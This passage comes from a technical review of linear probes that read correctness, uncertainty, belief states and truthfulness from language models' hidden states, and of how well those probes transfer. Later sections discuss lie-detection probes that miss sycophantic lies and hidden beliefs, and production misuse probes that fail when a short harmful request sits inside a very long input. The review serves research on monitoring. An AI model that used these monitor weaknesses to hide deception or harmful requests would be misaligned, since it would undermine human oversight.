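Azaria and Mitchell trained a classifier on five topics and tested it on the sixth. Average accuracy was 71% for OPT-6.7B, using layer 20 of 32, and 83% for LLaMA-2-7B, using layer 16. The same kind of classifier reached 54% on sentence vectors from BERT. BERT is much smaller, so a stronger text encoder might do better.

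They also trained the classifier on randomly shuffled labels. It reached 62.5% accuracy on its training data, compared with 86.4% for the real labels, which shows that the real labels were easier to learn. They concluded that the classifier lacked the capacity to memorise the data completely, but the result doesn't show this. The classifier had about 1.1 million weights for roughly 5,000 training statements and made only five passes through the data, so it could almost certainly have memorised them with more training.

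The harder test used 245 statements that OPT-6.7B had written, about half of them true. At layer 28, the classifiers had an AUROC of 0.76 but an accuracy of only 64%, and they labelled about 70% of the statements true. Azaria and Mitchell then used 30% of the statements to choose a new threshold, raising it from 0.5 to an average of 0.88, and accuracy on the rest rose to 71%. The scores still helped somewhat to rank statements, but a score of 0.5 no longer indicated the same likelihood that a statement was true.

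### Semantic entropy probes

Correctness labels require someone to know the right answers. Kossen, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Semantic Entropy Probes*, avoid this by training a linear probe to predict how much a model's answers to a question vary in meaning. They build the training data as follows:

1. The model answers the question once, choosing the likeliest token at each step. They save a hidden state from the last token of the question or from the end of the answer.
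2. The model answers the same question ten more times, with tokens drawn at random according to its probabilities.
3. A second model compares the ten answers. Two answers go into the same group if each implies the other, as "Paris" and "It's Paris" do in reply to this question.
4. If $p_k$ is the share of answers in group $k$, the semantic entropy is

$$H = -\sum_k p_k \log p_k.$$

5. They divide the questions into high and low entropy and fit a logistic regression that predicts the category from the saved hidden state.

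If seven of the ten answers mean Paris, two mean Lyon and one means Marseille, the entropy is 0.80. It is 0 if all ten agree and 2.30 if all ten differ. The threshold between high and low entropy is the value that minimizes the total squared distance between the entropies and their category's average. The trained probe works without the ten extra answers or the second model.

Kossen and colleagues tested the method on four sets of questions with models from 3.8 to 70 billion parameters. For short answers, the AUROC for predicting high entropy was between 0.7 and 0.95 at the end of the answer and slightly lower before the answer began, so a system could decline a question before writing anything. One of the high scores, for Llama-2-7B on the biomedical set, is explained by the many yes-or-no questions in that set. Their answers have few possible meanings, so the probe could do well by recognising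 that type of question.

In another experiment, the prompts included a passage that contained the answer. Llama-2-7B's accuracy rose from 26% to 78%, and its average semantic entropy fell from 1.84 to 0.50. The probe's predicted probability of high entropy, which had clustered around 0.9 without the passage, also fell, even though the probe had not been trained on prompts with passages. This is evidence that the probe was not just recognising the topic of the question.

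Kossen and colleagues also used the same probes to detect wrong answers. On questions like those in the training data, the probes did about as well as linear correctness probes. On a dataset left out of the training, they scored 2.2 to 10.5 AUROC points higher, depending on the model and the length of the answers. Kossen and colleagues suggest that entropy is easier to read because it is a property of the model, whereas correctness also depends on the world. A correctness probe may also learn which subjects a model does badly on in one dataset, which is of little use in another.

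Neither kind of probe matched the methods that sample ten answers every time. The target, semantic entropy, also doesn't always track correctness. If a model answers "Lyon" every time, its semantic entropy is zero, so even a perfect semantic entropy probe would indicate low uncertainty about a wrong answer. It would indicate high uncertainty for the composite numbers, where every answer might be right.

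Making the labels now requires fewer samples. *Hallucination Detection on a Budget* describes a Bayesian estimate of semantic entropy that draws more samples for harder questions. It performed as well as the original method with 53% as many samples.

### Missing knowledge or many good answers

A model may be unsure of the next token because it lacks a fact or because the text could continue in many ways, and it is hard to label which is the case. *Distinguishing the Knowable from the Unknowable with Language Models* (Ahdritz et al., 2024) used a much larger model as a stand-in for the truth. If the larger model is confident where a small one is unsure, the small one probably lacks some knowledge, but if both are unsure, the text probably leaves the next token open.

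Linear probes on the frozen small model's hidden states could predict which of these was true, even on kinds of text they hadn't been fitted to. However, the labels are only as reliable as the larger model. A fact that neither model has learned gets the same label as an open question, and the larger model's confident errors are labeled as knowledge.

### Newer results, including code

Later work has mostly made correctness probes simpler or applied them to harder outputs. In *Simple Factuality Probes Detect Hallucinations in Long-Form Natural Language Generation*, Han, Band and colleagues report that probes on the hidden states of a single long answer perform about as well as methods that sample many answers.

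Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026), in *Correctness Is a Direction*, computed a difference of means between right and wrong answers from only 50 multiple-choice questions. On separate question-answer pairs, the resulting direction had an AUROC of 0.693 for telling right answers from wrong ones, compared with 0.578 for the log probability of the answer. The accuracy of a logistic regression fitted to the same 50 questions was always within 2.1 points of the direction's accuracy.

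When Armstrong and colleagues subtracted the hidden state for a question with no answer, instead of one with a wrong answer, the direction mostly reflected whether an answer was present. Gemma-2-2B's accuracy at choosing answers to science questions was 27.6% with this direction, 66.5% with the direction based on wrong answers, and 44.4% with log probabilities.

Log probability is a weak baseline for judging a probe because it depends on how the answer is worded. Kadavath and colleagues found that large models give well-calibrated probabilities when they are shown all the options and reply with a letter, and considered it crucial to show the options first. A probe that beats the log probability of a bare answer therefore doesn't show that the hidden states contain more than the model could express in a better format. The five models that Armstrong and colleagues tested were also small, with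 1 to 8 billion parameters.

Computer programs make good test material because running a program on test cases gives a less subjective label than judging a sentence. Klassert (2026), in *Introspective Uncertainty Estimation for LLM-Based Code Generation*, collected programs from four open-weight models on two standard programming benchmarks. The best probes on LiveCodeBench used the hidden state of a single token and had an AUROC of 0.90 and an F1 score of 0.96. More elaborate methods that combined many tokens brought no consistent improvement.

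Klassert's probes were small neural networks, ensembles of decision trees and recurrent networks, so the results don't show how well a linear probe would do. The F1 score combines the share of flagged cases that are positive with the share of positive cases that the probe flags. It needs careful interpretation because it rises when positive cases are common. If 90% of the programs belonged to the positive class, a probe that labelled every program positive would score 0.95.

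There is some evidence of a linear signal for correctness in code. Klassert describes a 2025 study in which Ribeiro and colleagues compared hidden states for correct and incorrect programs, found the main direction of the differences, and ranked new programs by their position along it. This ranking was better than rankings based on token probabilities or the model's stated confidence.

A programmer would also like to know which line is wrong. When a program was already known to be faulty, Klassert's best method ranked a faulty line among its top three candidates 81% of the time. Finding faulty lines in a mixture of correct and incorrect programs was much harder. The probe may also learn from false labels, because an incorrect program can pass an incomplete set of tests.

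### Training the model to report its confidence

If a probe misses information because the hidden states don't represent it linearly, training the model can change those states. Kapoor and colleagues (2024) did this in *Large Language Models Must Be Taught to Know What They Don't Know*, using a method called calibration tuning. According to *Calibrating LLM Confidence by Probing Perturbed Representation Stability* (2025), the method uses LoRA, which trains a small number of added weights, to make the model predict, when asked, whether its answer is right. A second term in the loss penalises changes to the probabilities of the model's ordinary output.

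Kapoor and colleagues concluded that a thousand graded answers were enough to beat their baselines, and that good performance required training the model's features, not just a classifier on top of them. Weaker performance is the main drawback of leaving the parameters unchanged. The size of the gap probably varies with the layer, the kind of question and the classifier. A fair comparison would give both methods the same graded answers and the same choice of layers.

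Fitting a probe to a frozen model's saved hidden states takes far less memory and computation than training through the layers. Calculating the penalty that discourages changes to the model's output can also take a lot of memory for long answers. Even with that penalty, training can change the output, which a passive probe can't do. A system can also run several probes on the same hidden states and replace one without affecting the others.

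Fine-tuning can also make the labels outdated, because they grade the original model's answers and training may change those answers. One way to avoid this is to switch the added weights off while the model answers and on while it assesses the answer, but that requires a second pass through the text. A probe only needs a weighted sum of the hidden state the model has already computed.

### Token probabilities, repeated sampling and stated confidence

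Several methods need neither a probe nor fine-tuning. *Factual Confidence of LLMs* compared some of them in 2024, with separate versions for judging a statement and for predicting from the question alone whether the model will answer correctly. The table compares the main options.

| Method | What it requires | Extra work per answer | Where it can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities | Access to output probabilities | Almost none | One answer with many wordings |
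| P(True) | Output probabilities, preferably worked examples | One short pass | Prompts without examples |
| Repeated sampling | Text alone | About ten more answers | The same wrong answer every time |
| Stated confidence | Text alone | A few more tokens | Confident wording without accuracy |
| Linear correctness probe | Hidden states and graded answers | One weighted sum | Unfamiliar kinds of question |
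| Fine-tuning for confidence | Parameters and graded answers | Usually one short pass | Side effects and unfamiliar questions |

Token probabilities can be a poor guide to whether a sentence is true. In one of Azaria and Mitchell's examples, OPT-6.7B gave "The Earth is flat" a probability about 18,000 times that of "The world is round and rotates", presumably because the false sentence is shorter and more familiar. Their classifier scored the false sentence 0.03 and the true one 0.62. Dividing the log probability by the number of tokens reduces the effect of length but doesn't remove the effect of familiar wording.

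A model's stated confidence, such as "I'm 90% sure", is the easiest estimate to obtain, but it may come from a different part of the hidden state than the information about correctness. *Not One Belief* (Tran, 2026) reports that Miao and Ungar found the direction of a linear correctness probe to be nearly orthogonal to the direction associated with a model's stated confidence. Miao and Ungar then used steering to bring the stated confidence closer to the probe's reading.

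The angle alone doesn't show whether stated confidence and the probe disagree. That requires comparing their readings on the same answers. In a space of 4,096 dimensions, two random directions are nearly always close to a right angle, with a typical cosine of about 0.016. Two orthogonal probes can also give matching readings. If two components of a hidden state are always equal, the weights (1, 0) and (0, 1) on those components are orthogonal but give the same score for every state.

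Behavioural evidence suggests that a model's stated confidence and its token probabilities measure different things. Tran describes an experiment by Kumaran in which models answered a question, stated their confidence and later chose whether to give the answer or withhold it. The stated confidence predicted this choice better than it predicted whether the answer was right. Calibrated token probabilities did track correctness. Stated confidence may therefore be closer to a decision about whether to commit to an answer than to an estimate of its accuracy.

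### Turning scores into probabilities

Suppose a probe estimates the probability that each of 100 answers is right. It gives 60 of them a probability of 0.9, and 48 of those are right. It gives the other 40 a probability of 0.3, and 16 of those are right. The observed frequencies are 0.8 and 0.4, so the probe's estimates are too high for the first group and too low for the second.

The usual summary is the expected calibration error (ECE). One sorts the predictions into groups, or bins, and averages the gap between predicted probability and observed frequency, weighted by the size of each bin:

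$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_k \frac{n_k}{n}\,\lvert \text{frequency right}_k - \text{average probability}_k \rvert.$$

Here it is 0.6 × |0.8 − 0.9| + 0.4 × |0.4 − 0.3| = 0.10.

One can correct the probabilities without refitting the probe. The first step is to convert each probability $p$ into its log-odds, $s = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, which for a logistic probe is simply the score before the logistic function. The second step is to fit a slope $a$ and a constant $c$ on labelled answers and use

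$$p' = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(as+c)}}.$$

The predicted probabilities, 0.9 and 0.3, have log-odds of 2.20 and −0.85. The observed frequencies, 0.8 and 0.4, have log-odds of 1.39 and −0.41. Multiplying the first pair of log-odds by a slope of about 0.59 and adding a constant of about 0.09 gives the second pair, so the corrected probabilities are 0.8 and 0.4 and the ECE on these answers is zero.

The correction doesn't change the ranking, because a positive slope keeps every higher score above every lower one. Pairing each of the 64 right answers with each of the 36 wrong ones gives 2,304 pairs. The right answer has the higher score in 48 × 24 = 1,152 pairs, and the scores are equal in 48 × 12 + 16 × 24 = 960. With ties counted as half, the AUROC is (1,152 + 480)/2,304, or about 0.71, before and after the correction.

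The correction needs testing on answers that were not used to fit it. An expected calibration error (ECE) of zero on the fitted answers is little evidence that it works, since two adjustable numbers can match two frequencies exactly. Small samples also produce some calibration error by chance. Even if the original probabilities of 0.9 and 0.3 had been exactly right, samples of 60 and 40 answers would have shown an average ECE of about 0.04.

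A low ECE doesn't make a probe useful either. A probe that gave all 100 answers a probability of 0.64, the share that were right, would have an ECE of zero but an AUROC of 0.5. The Brier score reflects both calibration and the ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. In the example, it is 0.202 for the original probabilities, 0.192 after the correction and 0.230 for the constant 0.64. Srey and colleagues found that internal variance was relatively well calibrated but had a lower AUROC than the best features.

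ECE figures from different papers may not be comparable, because ECE depends on how predictions are grouped into bins. Srey and colleagues use ten bins of equal width, while Kadavath and colleagues use ten bins with the same number of predictions in each.

Sometimes a single number is enough to correct a model's probabilities. Kadavath and colleagues found that a model trained on human preferences gave answer probabilities that were far too extreme. Dividing all its logits by 2.5 before the softmax largely fixed this on three sets of questions. Their P(IK) classifiers were harder to correct this way. On mathematical word problems, the classifier trained on trivia mostly gave probabilities that were too low, while the one trained on four tasks mostly gave probabilities that were too high.

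## Following uncertainty through reasoning and conversation

The probes in the last section read the model once per answer. But a language model computes a new hidden state for every token, so a researcher can also apply the same probe repeatedly as the model reasons or a conversation continues. The scores at successive tokens or turns form a time course. The probe and the model's parameters stay frozen, so any change in the score comes from changes in the hidden states as the text grows.

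Refitting the probe at every step would hide some of these changes. If the penalty excludes the constant, as it usually does, logistic regression gives an average probability on its training examples equal to the share of positive examples. Suppose a model answers 100 questions at each of two turns and gets 60 right both times, but all its hidden states move in the direction that the first probe associates with right answers. The frozen probe's average might rise from 0.6 to 0.8. A refitted probe would average 0.6 at both turns, because its lower constant would cancel the shift. Refitting can also create an apparent change, as in Jayabahu's comparison of system prompts.

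A refitted probe can still show whether a property is readable at a given step, since a frozen probe fails if the information moves to another direction. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* uses both kinds of probe. Its main models, from the Ouro family, run the text through the same layers four times, so each layer produces four hidden states per token. Probes fitted separately after each loop ranked finished candidate answers. At layer 8, they put one of the best candidates first in 40% of cases after the first loop, 56% after the second and 63% after the third, compared with 28% by chance.

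In the study, probes fitted on the first loop and applied unchanged after the fourth did 11 to 21 points worse than probes fitted there. But probes from the fourth loop worked nearly as well on the first loop as probes fitted to it. The model therefore probably uses much the same direction in every loop, rather than storing the information differently in each, and the signal in the first loop is too weak to estimate that direction well.

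### A test with a known answer

A time course is easier to judge when we can calculate what it should be, as we can for a hidden Markov process. Such a process moves at random between a few internal states and emits a token at each step. An observer sees the tokens but not the states, so the observer's belief is a set of probabilities, one for each state.

Suppose the machine has two states, A and B. It emits a 1 with probability 0.2 in A and 0.8 in B, and otherwise emits a 0. After each token, it stays in the same state with probability 0.9 and otherwise switches. An observer who starts with a probability of 0.5 for each state sees a 1. The probability that the machine was in A, emitted the 1 and stayed is 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.09. The probability that it was in B, emitted the 1 and switched to A is 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.04. These add up to 0.13 for A, and the same calculation gives 0.37 for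 B. Dividing both by their sum, 0.5, gives a new belief of 0.26 for A and 0.74 for B. A second 1 would change the belief to 0.16 for A and 0.84 for B, while a 0 would change it to 0.57 and 0.43.

In general, if $\eta$ is the list of probabilities and $T^{(x)}_{ij}$ is the chance that a machine in state $i$ emits token $x$ and moves to state $j$, the new belief is

$$\eta' = \frac{\eta\,T^{(x)}}{\eta\,T^{(x)}\mathbf{1}},$$

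where $\mathbf{1}$ is a column of ones, so the denominator is the sum of the numerator's entries.

In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (2024), Shai, Marzen and colleagues trained small transformers to predict the next token of such processes. The networks had four layers, hidden states of 64 numbers and a context of ten tokens. Their training data did not include the machine's states or the correct beliefs. One process, Mess3, has three states, so each belief is a point in a triangle whose corners represent certainty about a single state. The beliefs that an ideal observer can reach form a fractal, a pattern that repeats at ever smaller scales.

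Shai and colleagues then fitted a linear map from the final hidden state to the three probabilities, which amounts to three linear probes. The mapped points reproduced the fractal. The fractal emerged gradually during training, and it still appeared when they fitted the map to 20% of the inputs and tested it on the rest. When they shuffled the beliefs among the inputs, the map sent every point to the centre of the triangle, so the fractal wasn't simply a result of using it as the regression's target.

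A map that recovers the belief in Mess3 may have found only the next-token probabilities, which the network has to compute anyway, because the belief can be calculated from them. The same is true in the two-state example, where an observer with the belief (0.26, 0.74) expects a 1 next with probability 0.2 × 0.26 + 0.8 × 0.74 = 0.644, and one can work back from 0.644 to the belief.

Shai and colleagues separated beliefs from next-token predictions by using a process that emits two random bits, then a third that depends on whether they match. An ideal observer of this process can have 36 different beliefs, many of which predict the same next token. The distances between the beliefs recovered from the network matched the distances between the true beliefs with an $R^2$ of 0.95, where $R^2$ is the share of variation accounted for. They matched the distances between next-token probabilities with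 an $R^2$ of only 0.31. The network had kept distinctions that didn't affect the next token but could affect later ones.

In this case, however, no single layer contained the whole pattern. It appeared only when Shai and colleagues joined the hidden states of all layers, which also gave the regression more numbers to work with. They say they didn't test whether the network performs Bayesian updates. A hand-built transformer predicts this process perfectly without representing the beliefs linearly, so linear storage isn't inevitable. *Constrained belief updates explain geometric structures in transformer representations* (2025) goes further towards a mechanism, interpreting attention as moving information within the space of beliefs until the expected pattern appears.

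### Beliefs in ordinary language models

Shai and colleagues trained each network on the process they tested. In *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (2026), Balcells, Lee and colleagues instead gave sequences of 20,000 letters from 40 hidden Markov processes to six existing language models with up to 9 billion parameters. The parameters stayed fixed, so the models could learn about a process only from the prompt. The models' predictions improved over the first 5,000 to 10,000 letters and then levelled off.

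For each sequence, Balcells and colleagues fitted a linear map from hidden states to beliefs on 1,000 of the last 5,000 tokens and tested it on the other 4,000. At the best layer, $R^2$ was between 0.83 and 0.99, depending on the model and the process, but it was very low when the beliefs were shuffled. In two of the four families of processes, the hidden states also predicted the beliefs better than the true next-token probabilities could. In many cases, intermediate layers contained enough information to make better predictions than the model's output.

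High $R^2$ values are weaker evidence than they seem, though. In three of the families, much of the belief implied by recent letters was readable even from sequences in which each letter depended at most on the one before. *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text* (2026) reports a similar result for a model trained on text that another model had written while a hidden variable moved among eight states. A linear map recovered an ideal observer's beliefs from the trained model's hidden states, but $R^2$ was only about 0.08 lower for a control model that had seen the eight states just as often without learning how one leads to the next. Most of the readable information therefore seems to come from recognising the current state in the recent text, and a smaller part from having learned those transitions.

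Balcells and colleagues also changed the beliefs by moving the hidden states of the last ten tokens to where the map placed a different belief. In the last third of the layers, this shifted the next-token predictions towards those the new belief implies, while inserting a random belief did not. Since every belief includes a next-token prediction, that component alone could have caused the shift. They could also change the rest of the belief without changing the next-token prediction, but it is unresolved whether this affects later predictions.

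### Reading partial reasoning

Real questions usually have no formula for the right belief after each token, but researchers can check whether the model's answer is correct. Reasoning models write a long chain of thought before their final answer, and often reach an answer, write "wait" and try again. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right*, split these chains at words like "wait". Another model extracted the intermediate answer from each piece and graded it, and a probe predicted the grade from the last layer's hidden state at the end of the piece. The probes were small neural networks, but the best design found often had no hidden layer, which makes the probe linear.

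For an 8-billion-parameter model, the probe's AUROC was 0.80 to 0.84 on three sets of mathematics problems and 0.67 on logic puzzles. Across six models, the expected calibration error ranged from 0.01 to 0.14. Zhang and colleagues then stopped the reasoning as soon as the probe's probability passed a threshold, which reduced token use by up to 24% without lowering accuracy.

They conclude that the models contain information about correctness but fail to use it. But the saving shows only that an outside rule could have stopped the reasoning sooner. The models may use the same information with a more cautious threshold, for instance by rechecking an answer that is probably right.

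The probe also worked before an intermediate answer appeared. On one set of mathematics problems, its accuracy was about 65% a tenth of the way through a piece of reasoning, 69% halfway and 79% at the end. In these data, strong models got most of their intermediate answers right, so part of the 65% may reflect how common right answers were. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* cites work that predicts success even earlier, either before the reasoning starts (Afzal and colleagues) or after the first few tokens (David).

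*Exploring belief states in LLM chains of thought* tried something close to reading which answer a model will give, rather than predicting whether it will succeed. It used linear probes on Gemma-3-27B's reasoning about 500 two-option questions to predict which option was correct. The reasoning averaged 260 tokens, and the probes were applied to the last 100. Their accuracy stayed near chance until about the last 40 tokens and matched the model's own accuracy of 86% only in the last ten. With a different prompt, the answer was readable earlier, probably because that prompt made the model state its choice before calculating a probability.

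The two results are compatible, because a hidden state can show that the model is doing well on a question without containing the answer. The late rise could also have a technical cause. The study fitted each probe to all 100 positions at once, so it could have missed an answer that the model stored along a different direction earlier. It also had only 500 independent questions for hidden states with roughly 5,000 components.

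### Two answers to the same question

An early forecast can succeed because the text already contains the answer or because the question is easy. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* ran into both problems. It first read the reasoning up to the line where the model gives its final answer, but in 56% of the answers to one set of logic questions, the correct conclusion had already appeared earlier in the text. The study therefore read the first 48 tokens instead and kept only answers that had not yet stated a conclusion. A linear probe there predicted whether the final answer would be right with an AUROC of 0.758, compared with 0.515 for token probabilities.

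Difficulty explained much of this, since prompt length and the number of proof steps reached 0.686 without hidden states. The gain of only about 0.05 over question features, mentioned earlier, came from a second set of 1,164 harder questions and had a 95% interval of −0.006 to 0.109.

A stricter test compares right and wrong answers to the same question. Suppose a model answers an easy question correctly in three of four attempts and a hard one in one of four. A probe that only recognises difficulty might score every answer to the easy question 0.8 and every answer to the hard one 0.3. Of the 16 possible pairs of a right and a wrong answer, it ranks nine correctly, ties on six and gets one wrong, for an AUROC of 0.75. The six ties are the pairs that share a question, so its AUROC within questions is 0.5. Comparing answers within a question removes the effects of difficulty, topic and prompt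 wording, along with any other question features missing from the baseline.

On the second set, the probe ranked the right answer higher in 74% of 73 such pairs (95% interval 64% to 83%), compared with 52% for the baseline. The pairs came from only 43 questions, because the test can't use questions that the model always gets right or always gets wrong.

The comparison doesn't control for the 48 tokens the model has already written, which differ between the two answers. A classifier that used only the words of the prompt and those tokens did equally well, at 75%. The wrong answer also reached its conclusion sooner in 78% of all 237 pairs, including those from the training questions. On questions left out of the fitting, the probe correctly ranked 76% of the pairs in which the wrong answer concluded sooner, but only 52% of the others. It may therefore be detecting that the model is moving quickly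 to a conclusion, which the text also shows.

The result also hasn't carried over to other settings. The probe ranked 53% of pairs correctly on school mathematics problems and 57% on another version of the model, and both intervals include chance. The early probe is available sooner than four complete answers to a question, but once those answers and their level of agreement were available, it didn't measurably improve decisions about which answers to withhold.

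### After the user replies

Tran applied the same probe from one turn of a conversation to the next. A model answered a short factual question, and the user then asked again, agreed, or rejected the answer and supplied either a wrong or a correct one. The probe was a logistic regression on the last layer's hidden states, averaged over the answer's tokens. Tran fitted it to predict whether first answers were right and did not refit it for the main analysis.

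The table shows average changes from the first turn to the second for Qwen2.5-7B on 200 trivia questions. The model's accuracy on the first turn was 59.5%. Likelihood is the average probability the model assigns to the answer's tokens.

| User's second message | Accuracy afterwards | Stated confidence | Likelihood | Frozen probe | P(True) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asks again | 57.0% | −0.10 | +0.14 | +0.15 | +0.01 |
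| Agrees | 56.5% | −0.10 | +0.14 | +0.15 | 0.00 |
| Rejects the answer, supplies a wrong one | 44.5% | −0.17 | +0.02 | −0.03 | −0.26 |
| Rejects the answer, supplies the correct one | 84.5% | −0.15 | +0.09 | +0.17 | 0.00 |

The model's stated confidence fell after every message, even when accuracy rose by 25 points, while the probe's score usually rose. The score rose by 0.38 on average when the user merely asked again and the model kept a wrong answer, and by 0.64 when the user's correction led the model to switch to the right answer. It fell by about 0.35 when a wrong suggestion led the model to give up a right answer.

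Tran concludes that the probe follows the answer the model keeps rather than the truth. That fits the first of these changes, but the score rose most when the model changed its answer, and changes of answer moved the score toward the truth. The probe seems to track both. After users suggested wrong answers, its AUROC on held-out questions fell from 0.848 to 0.649, so it still carried some information about correctness. On the same conversations, the AUROC of P(True) stayed at about 0.86, and that of stated confidence rose from 0.564 to 0.729.

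The rise on wrong answers needs a further check because the probe separated the first answers in its training data perfectly. The wrong ones therefore started with scores near zero, and almost any change in the hidden states would have raised them. Tran then scored questions the probe had never seen. After a repeated question, the score still rose by 0.32 for Qwen2.5-7B, and no probe fitted to shuffled labels matched that rise. The score rose by 0.20 for Llama-3-8B and fell for Qwen2.5-14B, Mistral-7B and Phi-4. For Qwen2-7B, the interval for the change included zero.

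The finding is therefore specific to one model, with some support from a second. It is also exploratory. Tran registered two hypotheses in advance, and neither was confirmed. One was that the frozen probe would predict correctness after misleading persuasion better than stated confidence does. The steady fall in stated confidence is also specific to Qwen2.5-7B, since Phi-4's stated confidence rose after all four messages. The disagreement between measures does recur across models, so researchers studying confidence in conversation have to specify which measure they used.

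### Belief or forecast

A reading can reasonably be called a belief if we can say what it is about, how new evidence should change it, and what the model would do differently if it changed. The readings from hidden Markov processes come closest to meeting these conditions. They are about the hidden state of the process, Bayes' rule gives the correct value after each token, and changing them changes the model's predictions, although the next-token component may account for that effect.

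The Gemma probes detected a belief about which option was correct only shortly before the model answered. By then, they may be detecting the answer the model is about to write.

Correctness probes on partial reasoning predict whether the answer will turn out right. Their scores can be high because the question is easy or because the model isn't rushing, and neither is a belief about the answer. The only standard for the score after each token is that it should match how often such answers turn out right. The looped-model study found no sign that the model uses the information, and Tran makes no claim about what the model believes. These scores are better called forecasts than beliefs, and forecasts are enough for deciding when to stop the reasoning or which answers a person should check.

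## Whether a probe holds on new data and updated models

A probe can pass every test described so far and still fail later. Its weights and constant stay fixed, so new errors come from changes in the hidden states it reads. These may change because the inputs differ from the probe's training examples, which researchers call distribution shift, or because someone has updated the model and the same text now produces different hidden states.

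### Truth probes on other kinds of statement

In 2023, Marks and Tegmark fitted truth probes to one or two sets of simple statements and tested the probes on statements with other topics and sentence forms. Some probes were fitted only to statements that one number is larger or smaller than another, such as "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-four". On LLaMA-2-13B and LLaMA-2-70B, these probes were more than 95% accurate for statements about the meanings of Spanish words.

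Text probability could explain this result, because the true statements about Spanish words were also much more likely as text than the false ones (a correlation of 0.95). Marks and Tegmark therefore fitted other probes to separate likely from unlikely text. Those probes also did well on Spanish words, but they did worse than chance on some sets where the false statements were more likely as text. Their average accuracy was poor, which suggests that the truth probes detected more than text probability.

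Probes transferred better in larger models. In the 13B model, statements using "larger" and statements using "smaller" separated into true and false in opposite directions, so a probe fitted to one kind would tend to rank the other backwards. In the 70B model, both kinds separated in the same direction. Adding opposite statements to the training data also improved transfer.

Marks and Tegmark then tested whether the directions influenced the model's answers on new data. They added each direction to the hidden states of false statements about Spanish words and measured how far the model moved towards answering "TRUE". On their scale, 0 means no effect and 1 means the model treated the false statements like true ones. In the 13B model, a direction fitted to statements about cities by logistic regression scored 0.13, while the difference of means scored 0.77, although the two probes classified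 the Spanish statements about equally well. The effect wasn't specific to truth, since the difference of means between likely and unlikely text scored 0.70.

The best-known failure involves negation. In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) rebuilt Azaria and Mitchell's classifier for a LLaMA model with 33 billion parameters. They trained it on several topics and tested it on scientific facts, where it was 81% to 83% accurate, depending on the layer. On negated facts, such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun", accuracy fell to between 37% and 41%. A classifier that ignored the word "not" would have scored about 18%, so this one responded to negation, but too weakly to classify most of the negated statements correctly.

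They then added the original facts and 550 negated statements about companies to the training data. Accuracy on the negated facts rose only to between 53% and 60%. Levinstein and Herrmann concluded that the classifiers had probably learned a feature that accompanies truth in the training data. That seems right for these classifiers, which were neural networks with three hidden layers, applied to the last layer and two others near the end of the model. But the result doesn't show that a linear probe at a middle layer would fail in the same way, and the middle-layer linear probes that Poulis and colleagues fitted didn't fail that way.

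*Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) also disputes the conclusion, proposing that success on negated statements depends more on the language model than on the type of probe. But it counts any AUROC above 0.5 as success, which is too low a standard for a probe that someone intends to use.

### Newer tests of transfer

Recent work has found that probes transfer across some changes but fail across others that seem no larger. *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026) compares changes in register (the style of language), medical specialty, and corpus (the collection the questions came from) within medical question answering. Changing the register left the truth direction largely intact. Changing the corpus did more damage than changing the register or specialty, even when both collections consisted of exam questions. Negation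 also remained a problem.

*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) reports a similar mixture for Llama-3.3-70B. Probes had an AUROC above 0.95 on the kind of data they were trained on, and probes for five types of truth transferred well to one another. But they failed to detect sycophantic lies, in which the model tells users what they want to hear. A probe trained on what the paper calls "expectation-inverted" lying had an AUROC of about 0.28 on the five types of truth.

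Training may cause part of this separation. Probes transferred substantially better between sycophancy and the five types of truth in base models, which haven't yet been trained to act as assistants, than in chat models. A probe can therefore lose generality when its model is trained further, even if the probe's training data stay the same.

Srey and colleagues found that correctness probes also transfer unevenly across kinds of question. *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025) links such failures to the angles between probe directions, because transfer succeeded only between probes with similar directions. The title overstates the result, since the paper calls directions nearly orthogonal if their cosine similarity is below 0.5. A cosine of 0.5 is an angle of 60 degrees, far closer than two random directions would be.

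Even if probes fail to transfer between two datasets, a single direction may still work on both. Each probe may have relied on a cue specific to its own data, while a probe trained on both datasets might have found something they share. Training on varied data can therefore help, but only with the kinds of variation people think to include.

Deception is especially hard to cover in advance. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney (2026) compared four methods of detecting lies: two probes, a classifier based on token probabilities, and a language model that judged the written reasoning. When prompts told models to lie, all four methods worked better on more capable models, in a test of 31 models with 2 billion to 1 trillion parameters. On 13 models trained to hold hidden beliefs, the probes and the probability classifier did much worse, while the judge reached a balanced accuracy of 0.82. The judge had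 an advantage, because the procedure for confirming the hidden beliefs favoured those that were visible in the reasoning. Von Klinski and colleagues also found failures under role-play, so good results on prompted lies are weak evidence about other lies.

### A short passage in a long input

A probe can fail just because its input is long. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2026) describes probes that use the hidden states of Gemini 2.5 Flash to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The long test inputs averaged more than 900,000 tokens and were mostly computer code, with the request placed before, after or within it.

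A simple probe gives every token a score and averages the scores. Suppose that 20 relevant tokens score 5 each, every other token scores −1, and the probe flags an input when the average is above zero. If the input has 100 tokens, the average is (100 − 80)/100 = 0.2, so the probe flags it. If the same relevant passage appears in an input of 10,000 tokens, the average falls to (100 − 9,980)/10,000, or about −0.99, and the probe misses it because the other tokens outweigh the passage.

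Using the highest token score instead of the average avoids this, since the highest score is 5 in both cases. But a longer input is more likely to contain a stray high score. If each ordinary token independently had a one-in-a-million chance of exceeding the threshold, an ordinary input of 900,000 tokens would have a 59% chance of causing a false alarm.

A compromise is to average the scores over short windows and take the highest average. If one stray token scores 5 and the nine around it score −1, the ten-token average is −0.4, which is below the threshold, while ten neighbouring relevant tokens that each score 5 still average 5. Kramár and colleagues use ten-token windows and, much as in the attention probe that Kantamneni and colleagues tested, weight the tokens within each one. They also pass the hidden states through a small neural network first, so only the probes in the first two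 rows of the table are linear.

| Classifier | Missed, short inputs | Missed, long inputs | False alarms, long ordinary inputs | Weighted error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, average over tokens | 13.7% | 99.1% | 0.5% | 6.2% |
| Linear, highest moving average | 11.4% | 1.7% | 13.6% | 8.6% |
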